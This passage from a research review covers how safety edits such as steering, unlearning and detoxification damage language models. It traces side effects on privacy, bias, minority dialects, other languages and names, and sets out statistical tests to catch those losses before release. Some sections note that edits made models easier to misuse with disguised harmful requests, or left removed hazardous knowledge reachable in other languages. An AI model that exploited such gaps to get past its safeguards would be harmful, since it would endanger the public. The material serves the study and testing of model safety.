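By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any direction that changed the model's predictions too much on a collection of ordinary instructions. Without this simple check, entanglement often more than doubled. Like a retain set in unlearning, the check presumably protects only the behaviors those instructions exercise.

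Steering only when a prompt resembled the target, much as GUARD-IT does, worked fairly well for hallucination but badly for bias. This is probably because questions about bias look like ordinary questions, so the edit switched on too often.

*From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to the weights instead. It compared 14 models with the versions that existed before other researchers added a defence, such as unlearning or further training, using nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. Five of the defences aimed at safety, and the table shows how two other risks changed in those models.

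| Original model and defence | Private email addresses revealed | Errors in recognising stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, safety training | +3% | −31% |
| Llama 2, training against toxic text | No clear change | −26% |
| Vicuna, unlearning | +10% | +57% |
| Mistral, unlearning | +52% | +100% |
| Zephyr, unlearning | +27% | +1% |

These are relative changes, so a rise from 2 to 3 percent would appear as +50%. They show that a rate changed, but not how many people the change would affect.

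Zephyr is the closest example to the housing portal case, because its developers used the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge. After the edit, it complied with 37 percent fewer direct requests for private information but revealed more memorised email addresses. A developer who tested only direct requests would have reported an improvement in privacy.

Edits for fairness could also weaken safety. One such edit resembles ablation because it projects gender stereotypes out of the weights. It made the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worse for both the public and ordinary users. The edited model's rate of complying with harmful requests was 72 percent higher than the original's, and its rate of wrongly refusing harmless ones was 20 percent higher.

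Meng and colleagues trace these conflicts to individual neurons, the units inside a layer, that push two risks in opposite directions. In one Mistral model they found about 458 neurons linked to bias, 26 of which had the opposite effect on privacy. After most of the defences, such neurons had shifted in the direction matching the change in risk. This fits the earlier account of superposition, but thousands of other neurons also changed, so it doesn't prove that these few caused the conflict.

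The comparison did not include filters outside the model, so the results count against careless editing but do not show that the alternatives would have done better.

### Why a good benchmark score can mislead

An edit can leave general exams untouched and still damage a behaviour close to its target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three things that a precise edit should preserve:

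- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.
- Control specificity means that behaviours closely related to the target stay as they were.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also hold up on unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

In a review of 12 earlier works on steering, eight had checked general specificity in some form, two had looked at related behaviours, and none had tested whether those behaviours held up under pressure. The four benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used for their threshold rule also cover mainly general abilities.

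Goyal and Daumé's main experiment concerned models that refuse harmless requests, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four small models towards answering such requests. This edit restores a service instead of removing a danger, but the testing problem is the same. The table gives scores before and after steering with a method designed to preserve justified refusals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

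| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.68 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

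All four models did well on the first three tests, but the last column shows that each had become easier to misuse. A disguised harmful request produces activations close to those of a harmless one, so an edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

How Goyal and Daumé set the edit's strength may also explain part of the pattern. They chose the strength that best separated harmless requests from plain harmful ones on a set of practice questions. This in effect tuned the model for questions of that kind, and it did well on new ones but badly on the kind they had left out. They found a similar pattern in a second experiment, where they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. The models kept their general abilities but became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

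Reading surnames is a general ability in this scheme, but a developer could test general specificity with MMLU and still miss the fault in the portal, because no MMLU question requires a model to decide where a two-part surname ends.

An edit can improve a score for the wrong reason. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. In models that had only undergone initial training, this suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In finetuned models, which are closer to what companies release, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. They define "intervention fidelity" as the degree to which an edit affects a model as intended, and warn that aggregate scores can hide a lack of it.

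An invented example shows how. Suppose a model gives 40 stereotyped answers, 40 fair ones and 20 irrelevant ones.

| | Stereotyped | Fair | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| The edit works as intended | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| The edit misses its target | 40 | 50 | 10 |

If the developer counts only fair answers, both edits score 50, even though the second left every stereotyped answer in place. Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that finetuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, which would make it harder to change one behaviour alone.

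The form of a test also affects which side effects it detects. Many benchmarks check only the model's most likely one-word answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared longer answers from models before and after a change. One changed model had begun to add promotional content and occasional hate speech, neither of which showed up clearly in its one-word answers.

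### Editing during training

The damage may depend on when the developer makes the change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts that brought out malice, flattery or a habit of making things up. Even wrong answers to maths problems could bring out all three.

Steering against a bad trait after training largely removed it but lowered the model's MMLU score. Steering during training kept the model's behaviour good with little or no loss on MMLU. This may be because the rest of the model can adapt to a change made during training but not to one made afterwards.

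If this finding holds more widely, a developer who plans ahead can avoid some of the loss that supporters of the safety-first view consider justified. But the comparison of abilities relies on MMLU, which would not detect most of the side effects described above. The finding also concerns character traits, and a developer who discovers a danger after release can no longer steer the training.

Steering a finished model can reduce its general performance less than the alternatives do. *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, compared four ways of reducing social bias, including steering, finetuning and prompting, and found that steering lowered MMLU scores the least.

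### From small open models to a product

Apart from Claude 3 Sonnet, the models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger. Siu and colleagues saw similar patterns in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect them in larger models too. But *Steering off Course* (2025) reports tests of three steering methods on up to 36 models, with as many as 70 billion parameters, and many showed no improvement in the intended behaviour. Since even the intended effect varies this much between models, side effects measured in three small models can't reliably predict how large they will be in another model.

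The strength of the edits tested is another difficulty. Ong and colleagues used the widest range that still gave readable text, and Anthropic chose its range of −20 to 20 arbitrarily. A team preparing a release would more likely look for the weakest edit that meets its safety target, and would then see fewer side effects than these studies did. The reduction may be small if the target is to lower a model's score on hazard questions to the level of guessing, because that could take a strong edit.

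Most of the experiments also steer a model towards a topic, a manner or an opinion. Only the Zephyr model had hazardous knowledge removed, and Meng and colleagues tested it for bias, privacy and safety, not for ordinary tasks such as reading a form. I think the evidence is strong enough to put the burden of testing on a developer who says that an edit affects only its target, but a council can't use it to predict how many names the portal will misread.

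Nearly all the tests were in English. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tried other languages and found that the damage to the relevance and fluency of answers was often greater than in English. Combined results can also hide opposite effects on different groups, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found when it broke down the side effects of finetuning by country.

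## Do minority languages, dialects and names lose more?

A safety edit can treat groups of users unequally in two ways. It can make the service worse for a group, as it does for the housing applicants when the portal misreads their surnames, or it can fail to give a group the protection that everyone else gets. For example, if a developer uses only English texts to make a model forget how to build a weapon, the model may still explain it in Hindi. People often call both problems bias, but they need different tests and remedies, and only the first could explain what happened at the portal.

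A single model can be both less safe and less useful in languages with little training text. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test of GPT-4 in 19 languages. Harmful answers rose from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Javanese. The model followed instructions nearly always in English but only about 80 percent of the time in those languages. The test measured an old model as a whole, so it doesn't show the effect of an edit.

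Lucas and colleagues also reviewed 207 studies and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated languages of this kind. The shortage of reported losses in small languages is therefore weak evidence that edits don't cause such losses.

### Detoxification and African-American English

The clearest evidence of lost service concerns detoxification, which means stopping a model from producing slurs, insults and threats. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 medium, an early and fairly small model. Two were safety edits. One trained the model further on harmless text, and the other, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it wrote. The other two methods did not change the model. GeDi combined its predictions with those of a second model, and an output filter chose the least toxic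 of ten drafts.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The test texts were harmless tweets in African-American English, the same tweets reworded in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and 1,000 other harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

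PPLM made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about minorities. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English.

The paper's most striking result is that with GeDi at full strength, perplexity was almost 400 times higher on African-American English than on White-Aligned English, compared with about three times higher for the original model. GeDi isn't an internal edit, so this is weak evidence of how much harm an edit would do. But the gap also widened with the other methods as detoxification got stronger.

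Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' writing with the original's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models, including the one with an output filter, did worse on African-American English prompts in topic, fluency and style, and all of them tended to change the subject. The output filter's result counts against the view that developers should prefer safeguards outside the model, because a filter that relies on a biased classifier can degrade service for the same people as an edit that relies on it.

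The bias came from the comments that all four methods depended on, which people had labelled toxic or harmless. Labellers who didn't know African-American English often mistook it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the words for them often appear in toxic comments. Suppose that 30 percent of comments mentioning a group are toxic, compared with 5 percent of other comments. A classifier will learn this spurious correlation and treat a mention of the group as a sign of toxicity, even though 70 percent of the comments mentioning it are harmless. The detoxification method then pushes the model away from the group's words along with the abuse.

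Superposition can cause a similar loss, but a developer can check for an imbalance in who appears in the examples before editing anything. For a weapons edit, that means checking whether names from one country or language are common in the hazardous texts and rare in the harmless ones.

Later work suggests that the conditions for unequal losses still exist. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation in which harmful content detection became substantially less accurate across 50 dialects of English. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also found greater damage outside English, but it tested only Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, none of which is a small language, and it steered towards arbitrary topics rather than for safety.

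Earlier research outside language models also pointed to this risk. In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that training a model with a strong privacy guarantee reduced its accuracy most for groups with few examples. In 2020, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that compressing an image classifier could leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged while errors rose disproportionately for under-represented groups. Neither technique is a safety edit in the sense used here, but in both cases a change that looked harmless on average made the model less accurate for a small group.

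### When forgetting doesn't reach other languages

Research on unlearning in several languages has mostly studied whether the removed information can still be retrieved in some of them. In the usual test, researchers teach a model facts about invented authors, make it forget some of those authors, and then ask about them in various languages.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, did this in five languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, made it unlearn them in English, and then asked about them in the original language. The table shows the scores, which run from 0 to 100. A high score after unlearning means the model still knows the facts.

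| Language of the facts and questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 |
| German | 90 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 |

Languages that share an alphabet with English seem to lose more. Turkish, which isn't related to English but uses the Latin script, lost far more than Russian, which is related but uses Cyrillic.

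In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ten languages with Aya-Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use. After they used a method called gradient difference to make the model unlearn information about certain authors in English, the probability of a correct answer about those authors fell to almost zero in English, but to 25 percent of its former value in French and 88 percent in Hindi.

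Protection transferred across languages much better in the other experiment, which trained the model to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a national stereotype. Training in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. A habit of declining to answer may transfer more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

The widest test, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), covers 174 combinations of language and script. One method it tested was RMU, which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced for removing hazardous knowledge. When RMU had removed the facts in the language of training, the model had lost at least 90 percent of its access to them in only 18 percent of the other languages. In the worst language, it kept 75 percent of its access on average.

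The gaps also affected widely spoken languages. Russian was the worst case for RMU in 27 of 70 models, and English was the worst in 10. Script could matter too. After one model had unlearned a fact through Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, the probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the question was in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

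Who a gap harms depends on what the developer was trying to remove. If a model still reveals somebody's private details in Hindi, the gap harms people whose acquaintances speak Hindi. If it still explains a weapon in Hindi, it endangers everyone, because an attacker can use a translator. In the safety-first calculation, such a gap lowers r, the share of the risk that the edit removes, so a developer who measures r only in English will overestimate it.

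Steering can sometimes close a gap between languages. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used directions found in English activations to restore refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Igala, though the transfer failed under some conditions. Scores on the MMLU exam fell by less than 0.35 points. That is reassuring about general reasoning, but standard MMLU is in English, so it wouldn't show whether the models had become worse at ordinary tasks in Igbo.

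### What happened to the knowledge that models should keep

These studies also tested facts that the models were supposed to retain, so they provide evidence about lost service. In most cases, knowledge of those facts did not fall furthest in the languages with the least training text, which suggests that minority languages do not always lose more.

The table shows how much survived unlearning in English. For Aya, the figures are the probability of a correct answer as a share of its value before the edit. For Llama 2 and Qwen2, they are the percentage of answers that matched exactly. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested these two models in five languages, and both had scored close to 100 percent before the edit.

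| Model and method | Kept in English | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse 8B, gradient difference | 75.3% | From 89.6% (French) to 95.3% (Hindi) |
| Aya-Expanse 8B, negative preference optimisation | 97.8% | From 98.7% to 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, gradient difference | 87% | From 98% to 100% |
| Qwen2 7B, gradient difference | 0% | Chinese 86%, Korean 1%, German and Russian 0% |

In the first three rows, English speakers lost the most. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues point out that retained knowledge and forgetting followed the same pattern across languages. The edit had little effect in Hindi, so Hindi speakers kept nearly all of their service, but most of what the edit was supposed to remove also remained. In these experiments, languages that missed the protection usually avoided the damage as well.

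The choice of method mattered more than the language. Negative preference optimisation, which treats unwanted answers as ones to avoid, did little damage to retained knowledge in any language, but it also removed less than gradient difference did. In English, the targeted answers kept 26 percent of their former probability, compared with almost none under gradient difference. Xiang and colleagues used a related method and found only very small changes in retained knowledge, with no consistent pattern across their five languages.

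Qwen2 is the exception. After unlearning in English, it answered almost every question in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. An exact-match test gives a Chinese answer to a German question zero even if the content is right, so the scores exaggerate how much the model forgot. They are still a fair measure of lost service, since most people who ask a question in German can't use an answer in Chinese. Speakers of Chinese, the model's strongest language, kept their service. Nearly everyone else lost it, including speakers of English, the language used for the edit. The same procedure did not cause this confusion in Llama 2.

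The results for general writing ability were slightly different. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary web text before and after unlearning in each of the ten languages. Perplexity rose most in the language of the edit in six cases and in another language in the other four. After unlearning in English or French, it rose most in Indonesian. The extra loss was small, since unlearning in English raised perplexity by 0.71 in Indonesian, compared with an average of 0.55. The same rise also means less in a language where perplexity was already high.

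A developer could try to close the gaps in protection by unlearning in every language at once. Skow and colleagues tested this on nine models that had each learned the same facts in six languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that still revealed the whole fact | Gibberish answers | Average loss of probability on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
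| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Using all six languages instead of English alone hardly changed the damage to retained facts, but the model produced more than five times as much gibberish when asked about the forgotten facts. Three well-chosen languages gave most of the protection with the least damage to retained facts. These results are averages over all six languages, so they could hide a large loss in one of them.

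### Rare knowledge

Names from a small language are rare in training data, so they may be lost more easily if rare knowledge is more fragile. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them one group of biographies ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to forget facts from either the frequent or the rare group. In both cases the models stopped answering direct questions correctly, but when asked to complete a biography, they lost about 20 percent more of the rare information than of the frequent. The same pattern appeared in OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, for real facts such as capital cities and book authors.

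The researchers wanted the models to forget these facts. Krishnan and colleagues didn't compare rare and frequent facts among those they left alone, though it would be natural to expect rare knowledge to be more fragile there too. They did find that untargeted knowledge was damaged. In one of the small models, accuracy on questions about untargeted people fell by 25 percent, while the ability to complete their biographies fell by 10 percent. In OLMo, scores that rely on the probabilities of given answers, including a short version of MMLU, held steady even when the model became considerably worse at answering questions in its own words. The portal's task also requires the model to produce its own answer, because it has to write out the name.

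*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to contradict the finding about rare facts. It found that records with rare personal details usually leaked at least 20 percent more private information after unlearning. In a collection of Enron emails, for example, the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 only once. Wei and colleagues made copies of emails that differed only in having the rare code, so nothing else in the text could explain the difference.

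The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether a model could still produce a fact. Wei and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that a record had been in the training data. An unusual record can leave a recognisable trace even if the model no longer reproduces it. Their measure also counts forgetting too much as a leak, since that too reveals that the record was in the training data. "Minority" in their title means any value that is rare in the data, so the result concerns failures to protect unusual records, not directly ethnic or linguistic minorities.

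### How models treat names before any edit

Some names are hard for software to recognise even without an edit. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) lists May, Jordan and Brown, which are also a month, a country and a colour. Naming customs add to the difficulty, because some cultures put the family name first and others leave it out. According to the paper, earlier research found demographic bias in many older name-recognition tools, both commercial and open-source. Those tools weren't large language models, but taking half a surname for a place, as the portal does, would be a familiar kind of mistake.

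Language models add another difficulty because the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, keeps some names whole and splits others. It may store "Emily" as one token but build "Emilee" from "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 in all 12.

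A closer comparison used 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one group. At least one tokenizer kept 47.2 percent of the names associated with white people whole, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black people. The share was highest for white men's names, at 64.8 percent, and lowest for Black women's names, at 12.1 percent.

Rarity and length explain part of this gap. The percentages for white and Black names correspond to odds of 0.89 and 0.21, so without any adjustment the odds of staying whole for Black names are about 0.24 times those for white names. Nayeem and Rafiei put the ratio at 0.42 after adjusting for frequency, length and gender. Not every minority group shows this gap, though. Names associated with Asian people and Pacific Islanders stayed whole almost as often as white names, at 46.4 percent, and after the adjustment their odds of staying whole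 were higher than those for white names.

Splitting names into several tokens could make them more vulnerable to an edit, even one that had nothing to do with names. Suppose the model copies each token correctly 99 percent of the time before the edit and 97 percent after it, and that errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of copying a whole name correctly is the per-token rate raised to the power of the number of tokens.

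| Tokens in the name | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 94.1% | 83.3% | 10.8 |

These rates are invented, and real errors aren't independent, since the later pieces of a name are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. But the example shows that an edit that damages every token equally can still hurt some groups more, even with unbiased examples and no overlap between features.

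Nayeem and Rafiei also looked inside three small models. They paired whole names with split names that matched in frequency, length and associated group, and placed them in descriptions of job applicants, patients, borrowers and fellowship candidates. The models' internal leaning towards words such as "excellent" or "worried" differed systematically between whole and split names. They don't claim that splitting caused the difference, because nobody knows how often each name appeared in training. When they changed the activations along the directions involved, the models' later choices also changed. This second result is more relevant to an edit because it shows that changing the activations can alter how a model judges a person with a given name.

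*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) asked six models to fill a blank with one of two first names and collected 300,000 answers. The models tended to choose popular names and names associated with white people. A model can prefer one name and still read both correctly, so the study doesn't establish how often models misread names. The preference could affect how a model reads a name when the text is unclear and it has to guess.

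None of these studies compared how well a model reads names before and after a safety edit. The multilingual unlearning tests include many questions about named people, but they varied the language of the question and not the origin of the name. Hwang and colleagues kept every name in its English form so that the models wouldn't confuse one person with another.

In one example from Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, an edit garbled a name. They used French text to make Aya forget an invented author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, then asked in French about his awards. The model repeated "Mahfouz Kaité" over and over. But the edit targeted this author, unlike the housing applicants, who are bystanders.

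### How well the evidence fits the housing portal

The edit could have caused the portal's fault only if it damaged something besides weapons knowledge and the damage fell mainly on names from one language. There is strong evidence that edits have side effects in general. The evidence that these can fall mainly on a minority is also good, but it rests largely on Xu and colleagues, who tested one old model with a kind of edit whose training examples were biased against the groups that lost out. A weapons edit would work the same way only if its examples linked weapons with names from language A, which is possible and which the developer could check.

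The multilingual unlearning results count against a general rule that small languages lose more, since English often lost the most when the edit was in English. But they are a weaker guide to the portal, because those tests put the whole question in another language. The portal's form is in the majority language, and only the name comes from elsewhere. If the edit affects majority-language text most, a minority name on such a form gets none of the protection that a question written entirely in Hindi had. No one has tested minority names in majority-language text, which is probably the most common combination in public services.

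The size of the loss is the least certain part. Nothing in this research supports treating the portal's 40-point drop as typical, and the only collapse on that scale, in Qwen2, affected almost every language. I expect many careful edits to leave the handling of most names unchanged and an occasional one to noticeably harm a particular group. That is enough reason to test names before releasing an edited model, but it doesn't allow an applicant to show that the edit caused a rejection.

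The developer's defence is no stronger, because the lack of published name tests isn't evidence that the edit was harmless, and good average scores in 40 languages wouldn't prove it either. Both sides would need test results from before the edit. If the old version already misread 40 percent of language A names, the applicants have a serious complaint about the model, but the edit didn't make their service worse.

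## Can the losses be found before release?

A developer deserves more blame for missing a loss that an easy-to-run test would have found than for one that no reasonable test could have found. How hard a loss is to find depends on its size and on how many languages and tasks the developer has to check.

An overall score is little help. Suppose names from one language make up 1 percent of the test items, and accuracy on them falls from 90 to 60 percent while everything else stays the same. The overall score then falls by 1 percent of 30 points, or 0.3 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, saw a bigger change than that, 0.53 points on one benchmark, after merely moving a model to different hardware. (Rounding differs slightly between set-ups, and a tiny difference can tip the model towards another word.)

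The developer can score each language separately instead, but then each score rests on fewer items and chance affects it more.

### How many names to test

Suppose true accuracy on names from one language falls from 92 to 87 percent. The developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall (80 percent power) and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve.

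One option is to test the old version on one set of names and the new version on another. The number needed in each set is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.895 × 0.105) + 0.84 × √(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.87 × 0.13))² / 0.05² ≈ 590

The first square root measures how much the difference in accuracy would vary by chance if both versions were 89.5 percent accurate. The second measures how much it would vary by chance if the fall were real. The 0.05 at the end is the size of the fall.

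It's cheaper to give both versions the same names. Most names then produce the same result twice, and only the changes matter. Suppose 7 percent of the names are negative flips, read correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, and 2 percent are positive flips, which go the other way. The net fall is still 5 points, but the flips add up to only 9 percent, so

n = (1.96 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √(0.09 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 280

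Pairing helps because both versions tend to get the same difficult names wrong. If their errors were unrelated, about 12 percent of names would flip from right to wrong after the edit (0.92 × 0.13) and 7 percent from wrong to right (0.08 × 0.87), and the developer would again need about 590 names. A developer therefore has to run a small pilot, or guess the flip rates, before choosing the size of the test.

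The 280 names are enough for one language. If the developer tests 40 languages and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, a harmless edit will produce two false alarms on average. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by 40, which leaves 0.125 percent per language and replaces 1.96 with 3.23:

n = (3.23 × √0.09 + 0.84 × √(0.09 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 590 per language

Such corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that, after correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

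The size of the loss matters much more than the correction does. The table uses the same formulas with invented flip rates.

| Accuracy before and after | Negative and positive flips | Names needed for one language | Names needed for each of 40 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 4% and 2% | 1,180 | 2,480 |
| 92% and 87% | 7% and 2% | 280 | 590 |
| 92% and 82% | 12% and 2% | 110 | 230 |
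| 96% and 56% | 41% and 1% | 20 | 40 |

The last row is the loss for language A in the draft edit record. A developer could have found it with 40 names.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal curve are usually far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Kübler and colleagues avoid the problem by using an exact version of McNemar's test (1947). If an edit is harmless, each flip is equally likely to be negative or positive. Suppose 280 names produce 20 negative flips and 6 positive ones. A harmless edit would produce at least 20 negative flips out of 26 only about 0.5 percent of the time. That is good evidence of damage if the developer tested only one language, but it isn't enough if this was the worst result among 40 languages.

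The same calculation applies to language B in the draft record, which had a net loss of two forms. If five forms flipped one way and three the other, the chance of a result at least that bad is 36 percent.

A changed score doesn't by itself prove that an edit did damage. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same command twice on the same model, 1.3 percent of the scores changed, and changes that should have made no difference altered up to 2.8 percent.

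They also offer a test for damage confined to one part of a benchmark suite. It takes the task with the most convincing drop in score and estimates how often chance alone would produce a drop that convincing in any of the tasks. One compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.11 points overall, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.21), but the test for a single damaged task gave p = 0.014. They tested more than a dozen altered models, so one result like this might also be due to chance, but a developer would still have good reason to recheck that task.

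Asking each question several times also helps detect smaller losses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a 198-question example in which sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports a similar gain on a coding test with 164 problems, from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Repetition removes only the randomness in the answers, so it can't make up for a list with too few names on it.

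### A name test for the housing portal

A developer could build the following test for the portal. Nobody appears to have run one like it on a safety edit.

| Part of the test | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 590 per language, written by speakers, both common and rare | An outsider may overlook particles, two-part surnames and names that are also places |
| Spelling | Native script and the romanised forms people use, such as Юлія, Yuliia and Yulia | Official records often hold a different spelling from the form |
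| Forms | In the majority language, identical except for the name | This is the combination the portal handles |
| Tasks | Copy the name, extract it from a form, match it to a record | The model might copy a name correctly and still split it in the wrong place |
| False matches | Pairs of different people with similar names | A model that matched everybody would otherwise score perfectly |
| Check for noise | Run the unedited version twice | Shows how many flips occur without an edit |
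| Check for sensitivity | Run a deliberately over-strong edit | Shows that the test can detect damage at all |

The last two checks are common in other experimental sciences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test for changes in output quality that used both, along with limits fixed in advance.

Forms built on the same name aren't independent items, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on another. With four forms per name and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, 280 forms give only as much information as 280 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 112, independent ones. The simplest solution is to score each name once, as correct only if the model handles all its forms correctly.

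The developer should also decide before testing when to stop and what result would block the release. Otherwise it could keep adding names until a bad result faded, or stop while the sample was too small to show a loss. Finding no significant loss in a test of 50 names is weak evidence that there is none.

A better rule makes the developer show that any loss is small. For each language, it would take the observed net loss and add 1.96 standard errors, which gives an upper limit on the real loss. The rule could then work like this:

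- If the limit is below 5 points in every language, the developer releases the edit and publishes the results.
- If the observed loss is 5 points or more in any language, the developer repairs the edit first.
- In any other case, the developer tests a second batch of 590 names in the doubtful languages. It prepared this batch in advance, and it repairs the edit if the limit for both batches together is still 5 points or more.

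Suppose 2 percent of names flip each way, so there is no net loss. With 590 names, the limit is 1.6 points and the language passes. With 50 names, the limit is 5.5 points and the language doesn't pass, so the developer gains nothing by running a tiny test.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a similar tool for text classifiers. The tool compares each new version with the last accepted one on a fixed set of examples, and blocks the release if performance falls past a preset threshold. It also stores a digital fingerprint of the examples, so nobody can change them unnoticed between versions. In one trial, a retrained classifier's accuracy rose from 46 to 73 percent, but the tool blocked the update because the share of answers that survived the addition of a few extra spaces fell from 69 to 45 percent.

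Alteron compares versions only on original examples that both classify correctly, which isolates the effect of the added spaces. The portal's name test would also have to include names that only the old version reads correctly, since those are the losses.

Developers can shorten a test by dropping items that never seem to change, but this is risky for a safety edit. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some added randomness and dropped every question whose score stayed the same. The dropped questions made up almost half of a large benchmark and included 14 percent of the flips that one form of compression caused. An edit aimed at a particular direction could well disturb names that random noise does not affect. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips, in which a correct answer becomes wrong, can affect even answers that the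 old model gave with high confidence.

### Predicting the damage from unlearning

A developer often has several possible edits, and a forecast could show which to test first or reject immediately. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to forecast the damage from unlearning. They sorted English Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then made two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, unlearn each set by three different methods.

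Researchers measured the damage in three layers: the forgotten passages, other passages on the same topic, and passages on different topics. Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.2 times its former value in the first layer, 3.8 times in the second and 2.4 times in the third. For every model and method, the damage was greatest in the first layer and least in the third, but the amounts varied. Negative preference optimisation and a third method, UNDIAL, raised perplexity to at most 1.65 times its former value even on the forgotten passages.

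Perplexity overstates the practical loss. When Su and colleagues gave the Llama models multiple-choice questions on the passages, accuracy fell by 9.3 points in the first layer, 3.6 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Still, a developer who unlearned one topic this way would also slightly damage all the others.

The forecast comes from what they call an auditor, a statistical model that predicts how much damage will spill over from one set of texts to another:

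spillover = log(rise in perplexity on the other texts) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

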